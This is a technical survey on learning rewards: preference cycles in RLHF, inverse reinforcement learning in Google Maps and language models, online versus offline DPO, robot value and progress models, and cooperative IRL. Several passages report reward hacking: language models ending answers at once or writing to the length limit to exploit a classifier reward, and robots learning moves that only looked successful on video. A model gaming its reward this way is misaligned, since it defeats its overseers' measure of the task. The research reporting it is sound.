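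A reward model can also favor an answer other than the majority's first choice when majority preferences don't form a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) builds on earlier work showing that RLHF behaves like a Borda count, which favors the option with the highest average win rate against the others. Suppose three of five people rank the answers B, R, G and the other two rank them R, G, B. Most people put B first, but R wins 70% of its comparisons and B wins only 60%, so the model learns to answer R.

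One reply is to stop using a single score. Swamy and his colleagues have a model generate several answers, ask a judge to compare them in pairs, and reward each answer by its share of wins. In the three-way cycle, the model should ideally give each answer a third of the time, because raters wouldn't on average prefer any single answer to that mixture. In simulated control tasks with artificial cycles, this method found such mixtures, while training on a reward model always settled on one behavior. For a chatbot, though, choosing at random may be a poor compromise if the groups are different users who could each get the answer they prefer.

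Another approach is to model the cycles explicitly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that a ranking can express and a part that it can't. It notes that earlier models, which compare answers directly in pairs, can also represent cycles, but that the computation needed to rank a set of answers grows with the square of their number.

It is less clear how often cycles matter in practice. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses test data with cycles, but the researchers created them by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one pair to the next. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that even when preferences contain cycles, one answer can still beat all the others, which makes it the obvious best choice.

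Researchers have directly measured how often AI judges' preferences form cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judgments of long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5, all older models. A cycle in one judge's answers reflects that judge's inconsistency, not disagreement between groups. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) links part of the problem to judges that favor an answer because of its position. It proposes comparing every contestant with every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results.

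Some apparent cycles in people's preferences may also be noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. With errors of that size, collecting more reliable answers may help more than using a model that can represent cycles.

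## Where does inverse reinforcement learning still beat copying?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) still has an advantage over copying in route planning, where a map supplies the dynamics and one learned reward can serve every destination. The largest published test was on Google Maps, but Google compared IRL with hand-tuned scoring, not with a cloned policy. For language models, several groups have improved on cloning by learning a reward from the same demonstrations, but the gains were mostly modest or required extra computation.

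### Two hundred million road segments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) treats the world's roads as one planning problem with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment, and each action is a turn onto another segment. The demonstrations were 110 million anonymized trips by people using Google's navigation, with another 10 million held back for testing. The average drive was 9.7 kilometers and covered about 100 segments. The reward features included predicted travel time, distance, speed limit, road surface and road type.

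Barnes and colleagues compared the learned reward with two older ways of choosing a route. One picks the fastest route, and the other adds penalties that engineers tuned by hand for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. A suggested route counted as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. The final driving model took 1.4 GPU-years to train and was 15.9% more accurate than the hand-tuned penalties. For two-wheelers, such as scooters and mopeds, the gain was 24.1%.

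Both figures are relative gains. Worldwide driving accuracy rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, so about half of the suggested routes still differed from the driver's at some point. The average overlap between the two routes rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. Google had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so that figure comes from nine test cities, where accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The tuned penalties were also a weak baseline there, since choosing the fastest route scored slightly higher, at 45.1%.

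Many of the recorded drivers were presumably following routes that Google Maps had suggested. That would favor the older scoring and make the improvement look smaller than it was. The new reward would also partly reflect the old system's route suggestions as well as the drivers' preferences.

Barnes (2023) reported in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, a post on Google's research blog, that the new reward had also improved routes for users in live experiments, but gave no figures for those experiments.

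### One set of scores for every destination

Routing suits IRL because the destination changes with every request, while drivers' preferences among roads change much less. A planner can use the same road scores for every trip and change only the destination. A policy, by contrast, has to specify which way to turn on each segment for each destination. With 200 million segments and as many destinations, a table of those turns would need 4 × 10¹⁶ entries. Google's largest reward model has about 360 million parameters, roughly one for every link between two segments.

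A neural network could avoid the enormous table by taking the destination as an input. But for every request, it would have to run at each of the hundred or so choices on an average drive. Google instead calculates and stores all the scores in advance. When a request arrives, a fast graph search finds the route with the highest total.

### Planning ten turns ahead

Training is harder than serving routes, because it involves repeated planning. Finding a single best route is cheap, but the maximum-entropy model's sum over all routes takes much longer. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in a method called receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP):

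1. Take a recorded trip. For every segment, use an ordinary shortest-path search to find the highest total reward from there to the destination.
2. Revise these values H times, where H is the horizon. Each revision replaces the value of the best option with a sum over all options, $v(s) \leftarrow \log\sum_a \exp(r(s,a) + v(s'))$. For the commuter, the best route to the station is worth −4, while counting both routes gives log(0.0183 + 0.0067) = −3.69.
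3. Turn the revised values into a probability for each turn.
4. From each segment of the recorded trip, predict how the drive continues. Use these probabilities for the next H turns and the single best route after that.
5. Make the same predictions again, but start each one with the turn the driver really took. Raise the reward of links that appear more often in these predictions than in the earlier ones, and lower the reward of links that appear less often.

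Three older methods are special cases of RHIP with different horizons, H. With H at 0, RHIP reduces to maximum margin planning, the method behind early work on off-road vehicles. With H at 1, it reduces to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H, it becomes the maximum-entropy model. A horizon of 10 gave the best accuracy and made training 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby alternatives and only approximating the rest of the trip.

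A finite horizon also avoids a mathematical problem with loops. If every segment offers two onward turns, each with reward r, there are 2ⁿ ways to make n turns, each with weight exp(nr). The sum over drives of every length is finite only if 2exp(r) is less than 1, which means r must be below about −0.69. If training pushes the rewards too close to zero, this maximum-entropy sum becomes infinite. Barnes and colleagues proved the general version of this condition after seeing sudden jumps in the training loss.

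They also made the problem smaller by dividing the world into regions and training a separate reward for each. Within each region, they merged segments that had only one exit and split up complicated junctions, which made training 2.7 times as fast and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### More parameters mattered more than a better algorithm

Barnes and colleagues tested each algorithm with four kinds of reward in the nine test cities. The table shows driving accuracy. On the same trips, the fastest route scored 40.3% and the tuned penalties scored 42.7%.

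| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Maximum margin | Bayesian IRL | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 42.4% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| One parameter per link | 360 million | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Network plus one per link | 360 million | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 50.3% |

RHIP gained almost five points when the reward went from the simplest to the largest. Switching among Bayesian IRL, maximum entropy and RHIP never changed the result by more than about 0.8 points. Only maximum margin planning was clearly worse, and with a simple reward it did slightly worse than the tuned penalties it started from.

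RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 points for driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant, but neither p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Their test is conservative because it ignores that every method was scored on the same trips. Even so, RHIP's main benefit was faster training.

The per-link reward also has a weakness that doesn't show up in accuracy. Under RHIP, it gave the driver's actual route an average log-probability of −26.7, compared with −3.9 for the weighted sum. These averages correspond to probabilities of about one in 400 billion and one in 50. Much of the difference may come from a minority of routes to which the model assigned almost no probability. The weakness does little harm when the aim is to suggest one good route, but it would mislead anyone forecasting how traffic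 divides among several. Adding the neural network largely fixed the problem in the test cities.

These results only partly support the claim that a reward is a compact description of a task. The 360 million parameters are far fewer than the entries in a table of turns for every destination, but for a single destination, a table of rewards and a table of turns would be about the same size. The weighted sum is much closer to the short list of preferences that early researchers had in mind, and it accounted for 2.8 of the 7.6 points that the full method gained over the tuned penalties. Most of the rest came from scores attached to particular places.

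Such scores can't transfer to a new road, because nobody has driven it yet. Barnes and colleagues also found that models did worse outside the region where they were trained, which suggests that preferences vary from place to place. The system works worldwide mainly because Google has trips from nearly everywhere, and much less because it learned a general rule for how people like to drive.

### The gate in Nottingham

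Engineers could inspect the per-link scores. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a gated road on drivers' preferred route as private, so Google Maps sent people on a long, narrow detour. Many drivers used the road anyway because its large gate is almost never closed, and training gave that segment a large positive correction.

Barnes and colleagues found other errors by looking at the largest corrections in a region. In Spokane, the map listed a stretch of road as drivable even though flexible posts blocked it, and training gave that stretch a large penalty. In Syracuse, one segment is closed only some of the time. A fixed score can compensate for the map being too restrictive about that segment, but it can't reflect whether the road is open on a given day.

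This is good evidence that people can use a learned reward to find faults. However, the engineers could only tell from a large score where to look. They needed the map and knowledge of the place to discover the gate, and someone who took the score literally would wrongly conclude that drivers prefer gates. The published cases are also only a few striking examples, and Barnes and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict routes from the scores.

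The design made inspection easier because each per-link parameter affects one place and training penalized large values, so unusual places stood out. The neural network's parameters affect every road, and no single one has a meaning an engineer could check in the same way. Inspectability therefore seems to depend on building the reward from small, local parts, and learning a reward instead of a policy doesn't guarantee it.

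### The missing comparison with cloning

Google's main results show that IRL beat hand-tuning, but they don't include a cloned policy, so they don't show whether IRL would have beaten copying. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, compared the two on taxi trips in part of Shanghai's road network. They adapted adversarial IRL and tested it against behavior cloning, GAIL and standard transport research models. It predicted routes better than all of them, including when training data were limited and when the destination was missing from the training data.

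Their result supports the argument for rewards, but their reward, unlike Google's, depends on the destination, so a driver's preferences can change near the end of a trip. This may improve predictions, but a planner can no longer reuse one stored set of scores for every request.

Cloning may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the trips people already make. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) explain in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a city planning a toll or a road closure needs a reward that stays the same after the change. It also needs a model of congestion, because drivers who switch roads slow each other down. Tran and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found it strong for planning on large networks but still limited for real interventions and for transfer between networks. They also note that recursive logit, an established route-choice model, uses the same recursion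 as maximum-entropy IRL under certain assumptions, so some transport researchers have in effect been using IRL already.

### Getting more out of sample answers

Text generation also has known dynamics. Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to teach a pretrained language model from sample answers, is a form of behavior cloning. Several groups have tried to learn more from the same answers by also extracting a reward.

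The cheapest version barely changes fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn so that it minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[-\log \pi(a|s) + \lambda\left(v(s) + \log \pi(a|s) - \gamma\, v(s')\right)^2\right]$$

where v(s) is an estimated value of the text so far. With λ at 0, this is ordinary cloning. The squared term links the probability of each token to the change in value it brings about, so training takes later tokens into account. The method needs only the recorded answers. For a model with 3 billion parameters, each update took about 1.4 seconds instead of 1.0, and having the model generate new text during training would have added another 1.8.

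Wulfmeier and colleagues found small gains on summaries and mathematics problems, along with more varied answers. On English-to-German translation, cloning scored 32.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and the new method scored 34.6 at the value of λ that did best on separate development data. Gains were larger for longer answers and smaller datasets. With the smallest set of summaries, only cloning got worse as training continued.

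Variety could help later training, because people can learn little by comparing near-identical answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

Letting the model practice on its own text made its answers more varied but improved their quality very little. A language model usually can't delete a token it has already produced, whereas a car that drifts out of its lane can steer back. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated this with two versions of a small grid problem. Practice raised the agent's success rate by more than 11% when it could return to its path after a mistake, but the difference was small and uncertain when it couldn't. One of IRL's main theoretical advantages over cloning is therefore weaker in text.

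They also found adversarial imitation hard to stabilize, for much the same reason that Orsini and colleagues had found with simulated robots. The model could avoid negative rewards from the classifier by ending its answer immediately, and when the rewards were positive, it often wrote until it reached the length limit.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, kept more of the classic IRL loop. They trained a reward model to score the demonstrations higher than the language model's latest answers, trained the language model to maximize that reward, and repeated both steps. In effect, this is preference learning without people having to compare answers.

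In a summarization test, Zeng and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on demonstrations from a larger one. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the larger model's 24% of the time when the small model had only been fine-tuned, and 33% of the time after the IRL steps. But the larger model had been trained with RLHF, so people's comparisons had shaped the demonstrations even though Zeng and colleagues collected no comparisons themselves.

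They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model that had already been fine-tuned. After two rounds, its average on a set of standard benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 62.8, and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded out of 10, rose from 5.4 to 6.6. These gains required much more computation than fine-tuning, since the model had to generate answers and train against a reward.

The reward model improved unevenly. On a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better, its average accuracy rose from 55.9% to 69.8%, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about what guessing would achieve. This may be because the chat demonstrations contained few refusals. Nobody could have found this fault by reading the reward model's parameters, the way engineers found the one with the gate in Nottingham. The reward model was also no smaller than the policy, because Zeng and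 colleagues built both from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

### Recognizing GPT-4

A reward learned from demonstrations can also reward the wrong thing. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, had GPT-4 write sample answers for two much smaller models. A classifier that compares GPT-4's answers with a small model's can succeed by detecting phrases GPT-4 often uses, just as a classifier for robot demonstrations can memorize where the blocks were. Sun and van der Schaar instead compared the small model's answers before and after fine-tuning. Both sets came from the same network, so differences in style were less likely to dominate.

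They used the learned reward to choose the best of many answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared the chosen answer with the fine-tuned model's ordinary output. On requests that tested harmlessness, the chosen answer won 67.7% of the time and lost 17.6%, and the rest were ties. On requests for help, it won 93.2% of the time.

These are the largest gains in this group of studies, but one side had many attempts and the other had only one. The comparison therefore shows that the reward could recognize better answers, but not that IRL had trained a better model. GPT-4 both provided the demonstrations and judged the results, so answers that resembled its own may have had an advantage. The comparison with preference learning was fairer because both rewards chose from many answers. The reward learned from demonstrations won more often on harmlessness (42.2% to 22.7%) and less often on helpfulness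 (31.8% to 38.3%).

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of learning a Q-function from demonstrations. They recovered a reward for each token from the fine-tuned model and used it to improve the model further on instruction-following tests. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred rewards for each step of an expert's reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) proposed training a model and a critic against each other on expert answers, for reasoning tasks that no program can check. IRL has less competition from automatic checks when experts can answer such questions well but new answers can't be scored reliably.

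### When a reward is worth learning

Google could run IRL on such a scale because road networks have known dynamics and planning on them takes little compute. Language models also have known dynamics, but generating and scoring whole answers takes a lot of compute. Wulfmeier and colleagues kept compute low by giving up most of the planning, and their gains were correspondingly modest. For most robots, the dynamics are unknown and planning takes a lot of compute.

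Inverse reinforcement learning helps when there are many possible goals, because even a large set of demonstrations covers few of them. Google had 110 million training trips for 4 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs of starting point and destination, or about one trip for every 360 million pairs. Almost every request is for a trip that nobody in the data has made, but a planner can assemble a route for it from scores learned on other trips. A pretrained language model already generalizes from one prompt to another, so a separate reward adds less.

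Scarce demonstrations also favored IRL in Shanghai, in Wulfmeier and colleagues' smallest dataset, and in the simulated reaching task where a robot arm had to go beyond its training area. But fewer demonstrations also make the reward less certain. A shortage therefore favors IRL only when a planner or easily obtained practice can fill in what the demonstrations leave out, and the reward is simple enough to learn from a few examples.

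## Why did reward models return without inverse reinforcement learning?

Reward models are now standard in language-model training and increasingly common in robotics, but most learn from judgments of success, progress or quality, and few learn from expert behavior alone. Training a policy against a reward model often works better than fitting the policy directly to the same data, which is puzzling because the reward model contains no information about the task that wasn't already in that data. The leading explanation is that judging how well a task was done is often simpler than doing it, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge.

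### The same comparisons, used in two ways

DPO fits a language model directly to people's comparisons, while RLHF fits a reward model first. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two methods produce the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model can express exactly the same preferences as the policy. Under those conditions the reward model is unnecessary. It can lose information from the comparisons but can't add any. Generating new answers from the policy adds no information about people's preferences either, because the reward model scores those answers rather than a person.

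Using a separate reward model improved results in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in two ways. The offline version ran DPO on the human comparisons. The online version generated 25 summaries of each post, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. Both started from the same fine-tuned model, relied on the same human comparisons and took the same number of training steps, yet GPT-4o rated the online version's summaries clearly higher. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with DPO, without new human data. When the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller shares of the data, the online version's lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

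*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports a large advantage for online training. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, online DPO's win rate was 56.6% higher than offline DPO's in relative terms. But all the versions trained with the same outside reward model, so this result shows the value of training on fresh answers, not that a reward model makes better use of a fixed set of human judgments.

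### Finding the way through a maze

Swamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to a *generation-verification gap*, which exists when checking a solution is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to check whether a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose which way to turn in every square.

On a grid of 10,000 squares with known walls, 14 well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the goal square, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Filling in a table with one of four moves for each square takes two answers per square, or 20,000 in total. Once the goal is known, a planner can fill in the table without further answers.

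Learning the goal first therefore shrinks the search. There are 4^10,000 possible tables of moves, but only about 10,000 of them lead to a single goal by the shortest route, if we ignore ties. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that if reinforcement learning finds the best policy exactly, the two-stage procedure gives the same result as fitting the data directly using only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They know of no practical way to search that smaller set except by learning a reward first.

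This is Ng and Russell's argument for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), that a reward describes a task more compactly than a policy does, now applied to comparisons. It needs an extra assumption today because reward models are usually as large as the policies they train. Two networks of the same size can represent equally complicated functions, so the argument works only if networks learn simple functions from fewer examples even when they could represent complicated ones. A good deal of evidence suggests that they do, though researchers disagree about why. Judging summaries does seem to be simple, since a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

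DPO also implies a reward, but without the same benefit. That reward comes from the policy's own log-probabilities, so it scores every token separately. In the maze, this is like scoring each turn, which requires already knowing the way. An ordinary reward model scores only the finished path. When Swamy and colleagues restricted a reward model to the token-by-token form, it predicted held-out human comparisons less accurately.

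### Other explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why online training might win:

| Proposed reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Fresh answers are valuable in themselves | Their scores come from a model trained on the old comparisons |
| Online training stays closer to the reference model | The lead remained when both versions used the same penalty |
| Extra answers make the optimization easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
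| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO model when all the comparisons came from one model's answers |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar ones, which still needs explaining |

The researchers acknowledge that these tests don't rule out a contribution from any of the five. Their own explanation leads to a riskier prediction, that online training should lose its lead when judging an output is as hard as producing one.

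They first tested this by asking for summaries of only two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan, and the lead shrank to about 1 percentage point. They also tested it by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one that a person wrote. Judging perfectly by this measure would require the human summary for every post, and a model that had those summaries could output them. With this score, online training gave no improvement, although a further round of offline training still raised the score slightly.

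Both results fit the prediction, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for improvement by any method. A reward model that has to identify what a person wrote may be inaccurate, and training against an inaccurate reward wouldn't help either. If the explanation is right, the lead should also disappear with enough human data. Swamy and colleagues didn't see this, and suggest their dataset was far too small.

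*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) disputes part of the reasoning. It proves that a model with a DPO-style reward can learn to recognize correct answers without learning to produce them. The researchers confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, round trips that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are easy to check but hard to find. Their models learned to check the cycles accurately but couldn't generate them. So the difficulty of generation can't be the general reason DPO-style rewards are less accurate. A simpler search may still partly explain the online version's lead in the summary experiments.

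Judging can also be hard to learn. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters had only limited success in learning to judge its own answers, and training against its judgments didn't improve the policy. The researchers needed a more capable judge and used one with 32 billion parameters. Its success is less puzzling because a larger judge brings in knowledge from its own training.

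*Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) makes a related argument for robots, proposing one that generates several possible actions, scores them with a learned verifier, and carries out the best. It cites a theorem by Setlur and colleagues about tasks that experts solve in many different ways. With n expert examples, the shortfall of a policy that imitates them shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while a verifier's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 100 times as much data, the imitator's shortfall falls at best to a tenth of its size, and the verifier's to a hundredth.

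### How RECAP learns from a robot's own attempts

The fullest example of learned evaluation in robotics is RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, applied it to a version of the company's vision-language-action model π0.6. As Physical Intelligence (2025) explains in a blog post about the same model, demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but it is very hard to get from there to succeeding every time. RECAP adds practice:

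1. The robot attempts the task, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, trains on all the demonstrations and attempts so far. It learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses those predictions to estimate whether each short stretch of movement gained or lost time.
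4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad. An extra line of text tells it which is which, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".
5. When the robot works, it always receives the positive line, so it produces the kind of action that gained time.

Behind step 2 is a reward that fits any task with a clear end. Every step costs one point, a successful attempt ends with no further cost, and a failed one ends with a large penalty. If V is the value function's prediction of the total still to come and $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step t, the advantage of the next N steps is

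$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 300 more steps to finish an espresso, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot has picked up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle, the second prediction might be 290 and the advantage −40. The robot won't fail until it tries to insert the portafilter into the machine, but a value function trained on many attempts can identify the grasp as the mistake. An action gets the positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task or if it is an operator's correction.

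Engineers wrote this reward rather than inferring it from an expert's behavior, and people supplied the success labels. The network therefore learned to predict the outcome early.

Amin and colleagues compared the final models with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. The time limits come from an earlier version of the paper (2025):

| Task | Time limit | Change with RECAP |
|---|---|---|
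| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Success was already near its maximum; more items folded per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Assembling, labeling and stacking a box | 600 seconds | Successes per hour fell in the first round of practice, then doubled in the second |

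The final models succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry. One of them made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In a separate test, the fine-tuned policy often folded a shirt with the collar in the wrong position. Two rounds of 600 unassisted attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

The final models had also seen hundreds of attempts that the fine-tuned ones hadn't, so the table doesn't separate the effect of the value function from that of the extra data. A comparison on T-shirts and shorts comes closer to separating them. Amin and colleagues gave the same data and value estimates to a method that trains mainly on the actions with the best estimates. It produced much slower policies and barely improved on fine-tuning. A version of PPO also did poorly. The results therefore depended a great deal on how the policy used the value estimates, as well as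 on having good ones.

Operators' corrections were useful, but people can't judge exactly when to step in, taking over disrupts the task, and a correction rarely teaches a robot to work faster. RECAP did worse on the same laundry task without the robot's own attempts. People still had to label every attempt and reset the scene afterwards.

In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026), a robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster than the people who taught it. A small policy and value network learned the task from 15 minutes of robot data, collected over two hours. The median attempt took 66 steps, compared with 146 for human operators and 228 for the original model. Half of the robot's attempts were faster than any demonstration.

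### Teaching a model to judge from video

Several groups have tried to remove the human labeler by training vision-language models to score videos of robots. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording in 24 collections of robot, human and simulated activity. They trained a model to estimate how far along the task each frame was, from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth. Nobody had to label the frames, because each frame's position in the recording determined its score.

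The model chose the exact answer only 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing, and came within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time. Even so, when the researchers weighted training data by its progress scores, the resulting policies beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four real-robot tasks they tried, which suggests that a rough score can be enough to sort better data from worse.

Training a policy on a reward model's score alone is a much harder test of the model, because the policy will learn to exploit the score's mistakes. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started robots with random actions and rewarded them only with a video model's estimate of progress. With the researchers' own model, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, nearly all of them in simulation. They did so on only 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini, both general-purpose models from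 2025. These models failed mainly through reward hacking, in which the robots learned behavior that looked like success on video but wasn't.

Schroeder and colleagues also trained a version of their model only on videos of experts, including some with segments played backwards to imitate setbacks. Reward hacking increased substantially. The model gave high scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal, probably because the training data had too few realistic examples of getting close and failing.

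### Does the score fall when the robot makes a mistake?

A common test of these models checks whether predicted progress rises over the course of a recording, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, point out that the test can also penalize a model for correctly lowering its estimate after a mistake.

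In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked instead at moments when a person controlling a robot had made a mistake and begun to correct it. A good model should score the scene lower at that moment than shortly before or after. They compared four models on four real-robot tasks. The first, TOPReward, uses an existing vision-language model to check whether the task is complete. The second, *Robometer* (2026), is a general robot reward model trained partly on comparisons between attempts. The third was their own version of RECAP's value function, and the fourth was their new method, ReTVL, which learns from marked corrections.

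| Model | Agreement with time order, clean attempts (1 is perfect) | Scored higher before the mistake | Scored higher after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.903 | 33% | 92% |
| Robometer | 0.994 | 9% | 83% |
| RECAP-style value function | 0.985 | 30% | 85% |
| ReTVL | 0.987 | 74% | 97% |

Robometer did best on the usual test but worst at detecting the errors in Qin and colleagues' recordings, such as a slightly misplaced grasp. It can detect more obvious failures. In its developers' own example, its estimate fell sharply when a robot dropped a marker, while that of RoboReward, a competing model, stayed high.

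Qin and colleagues trained policies on recordings of mixed quality and used the value models to give the bad stretches less weight. Plain cloning succeeded in 41% of trials, weighting by the RECAP-style values in 63%, and weighting by ReTVL in 80%. Each figure comes from only 80 trials, and the comparison used only RECAP's value function, not the rest of the method.

Wang and colleagues released a larger dataset for such tests, with 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the exact frames where something went wrong. On the bottle task, their model tracked progress with an average error of 3.3% of the full scale, compared with 3.5% for an earlier model, SARM. Their model's estimates were also much smoother, but SARM was better at putting moments in the right order. Only 263 of the recordings contain a mistake, and every recording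 ends in success, so researchers can't use the dataset to test whether a model would recognize an unfinished task.

### What demonstrations leave out

The new reward models draw on several kinds of data, each with its own gap:

| Data | What people provide | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success labels | A yes or no for each attempt | Whether the robot's own behavior worked | Doesn't show which action was responsible |
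| Progress by time order | Recordings of completed tasks | Roughly how far along a scene is | Counts pauses and mistakes as progress |
| Corrections | A takeover when something goes wrong | How to recover from the robot's own mistakes | Disruptive, uneven, and little help with speed |
| Comparisons | A choice between two attempts | Which of two imperfect attempts is better | At most one bit per answer |
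| Demonstrations alone | Recordings of an expert | What the expert chose to do | Few failures, and none of the learner's own |

Expert demonstrations lack examples of failure, so IRL compares the expert's behavior with the learner's. Adversarial imitation treats everything the learner does as worse than the expert's behavior, even when the learner succeeds. A success label removes the need for that assumption by recording whether the learner succeeded. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish IRL, which infers a reward that explains the expert's behavior, from progress models, which score how far a task has advanced regardless of how the robot does it.

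Some reward models still learn from demonstrations. Wu and colleagues trained their progress model almost entirely on them, assuming only that later frames are closer to completion. This assumption is cruder than IRL's and is wrong whenever the expert fumbles, but it turns every frame into a labeled example for supervised learning, with no need for dynamics or an inner planning loop.

The case for having an explicit reward has therefore held up better than the case for inferring one from an expert's behavior. Explicit rewards let robots learn from failed attempts and work faster than their teachers, and they helped language models learn more from the same comparisons. In most of these projects, people could easily judge the results themselves. Anyone can see whether a shirt is folded or a cup is full, so there was little reason to infer the goal from an expert's movements.

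## What does the record imply for teaching AI human values?

Value learning is the proposal to have AI infer what people want from what they do and say. This is a much harder task for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) than anything in robotics, because it is harder to check whether a machine has learned what a person cares about than whether it has folded a shirt. IRL's decline in robotics is only weak evidence against value learning, since many of the reasons for it were practical. A more serious, theoretical objection is that values can be inferred from behavior only with assumptions about how people make mistakes, and those assumptions are still needed when the AI learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

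### A reward that only the human knows

Stuart Russell, who brought IRL into machine learning in 1998, later built a program for AI safety around the related idea that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, turned this idea into a mathematical problem.

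"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" begins with two flaws in the simple plan of observing people, inferring their reward and giving it to a robot. First, the robot would adopt people's desires as its own. If someone makes coffee every morning, a robot with the same reward would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, ordinary IRL assumes an expert who works efficiently and ignores the robot, whereas a good teacher would stop to show where the spare coffee is, and a good student would ask what the steam button does.

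Cooperative IRL is a game in which the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows the parameters θ that determine it. Together they try to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the human's and the robot's actions at step t. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it observes the human.

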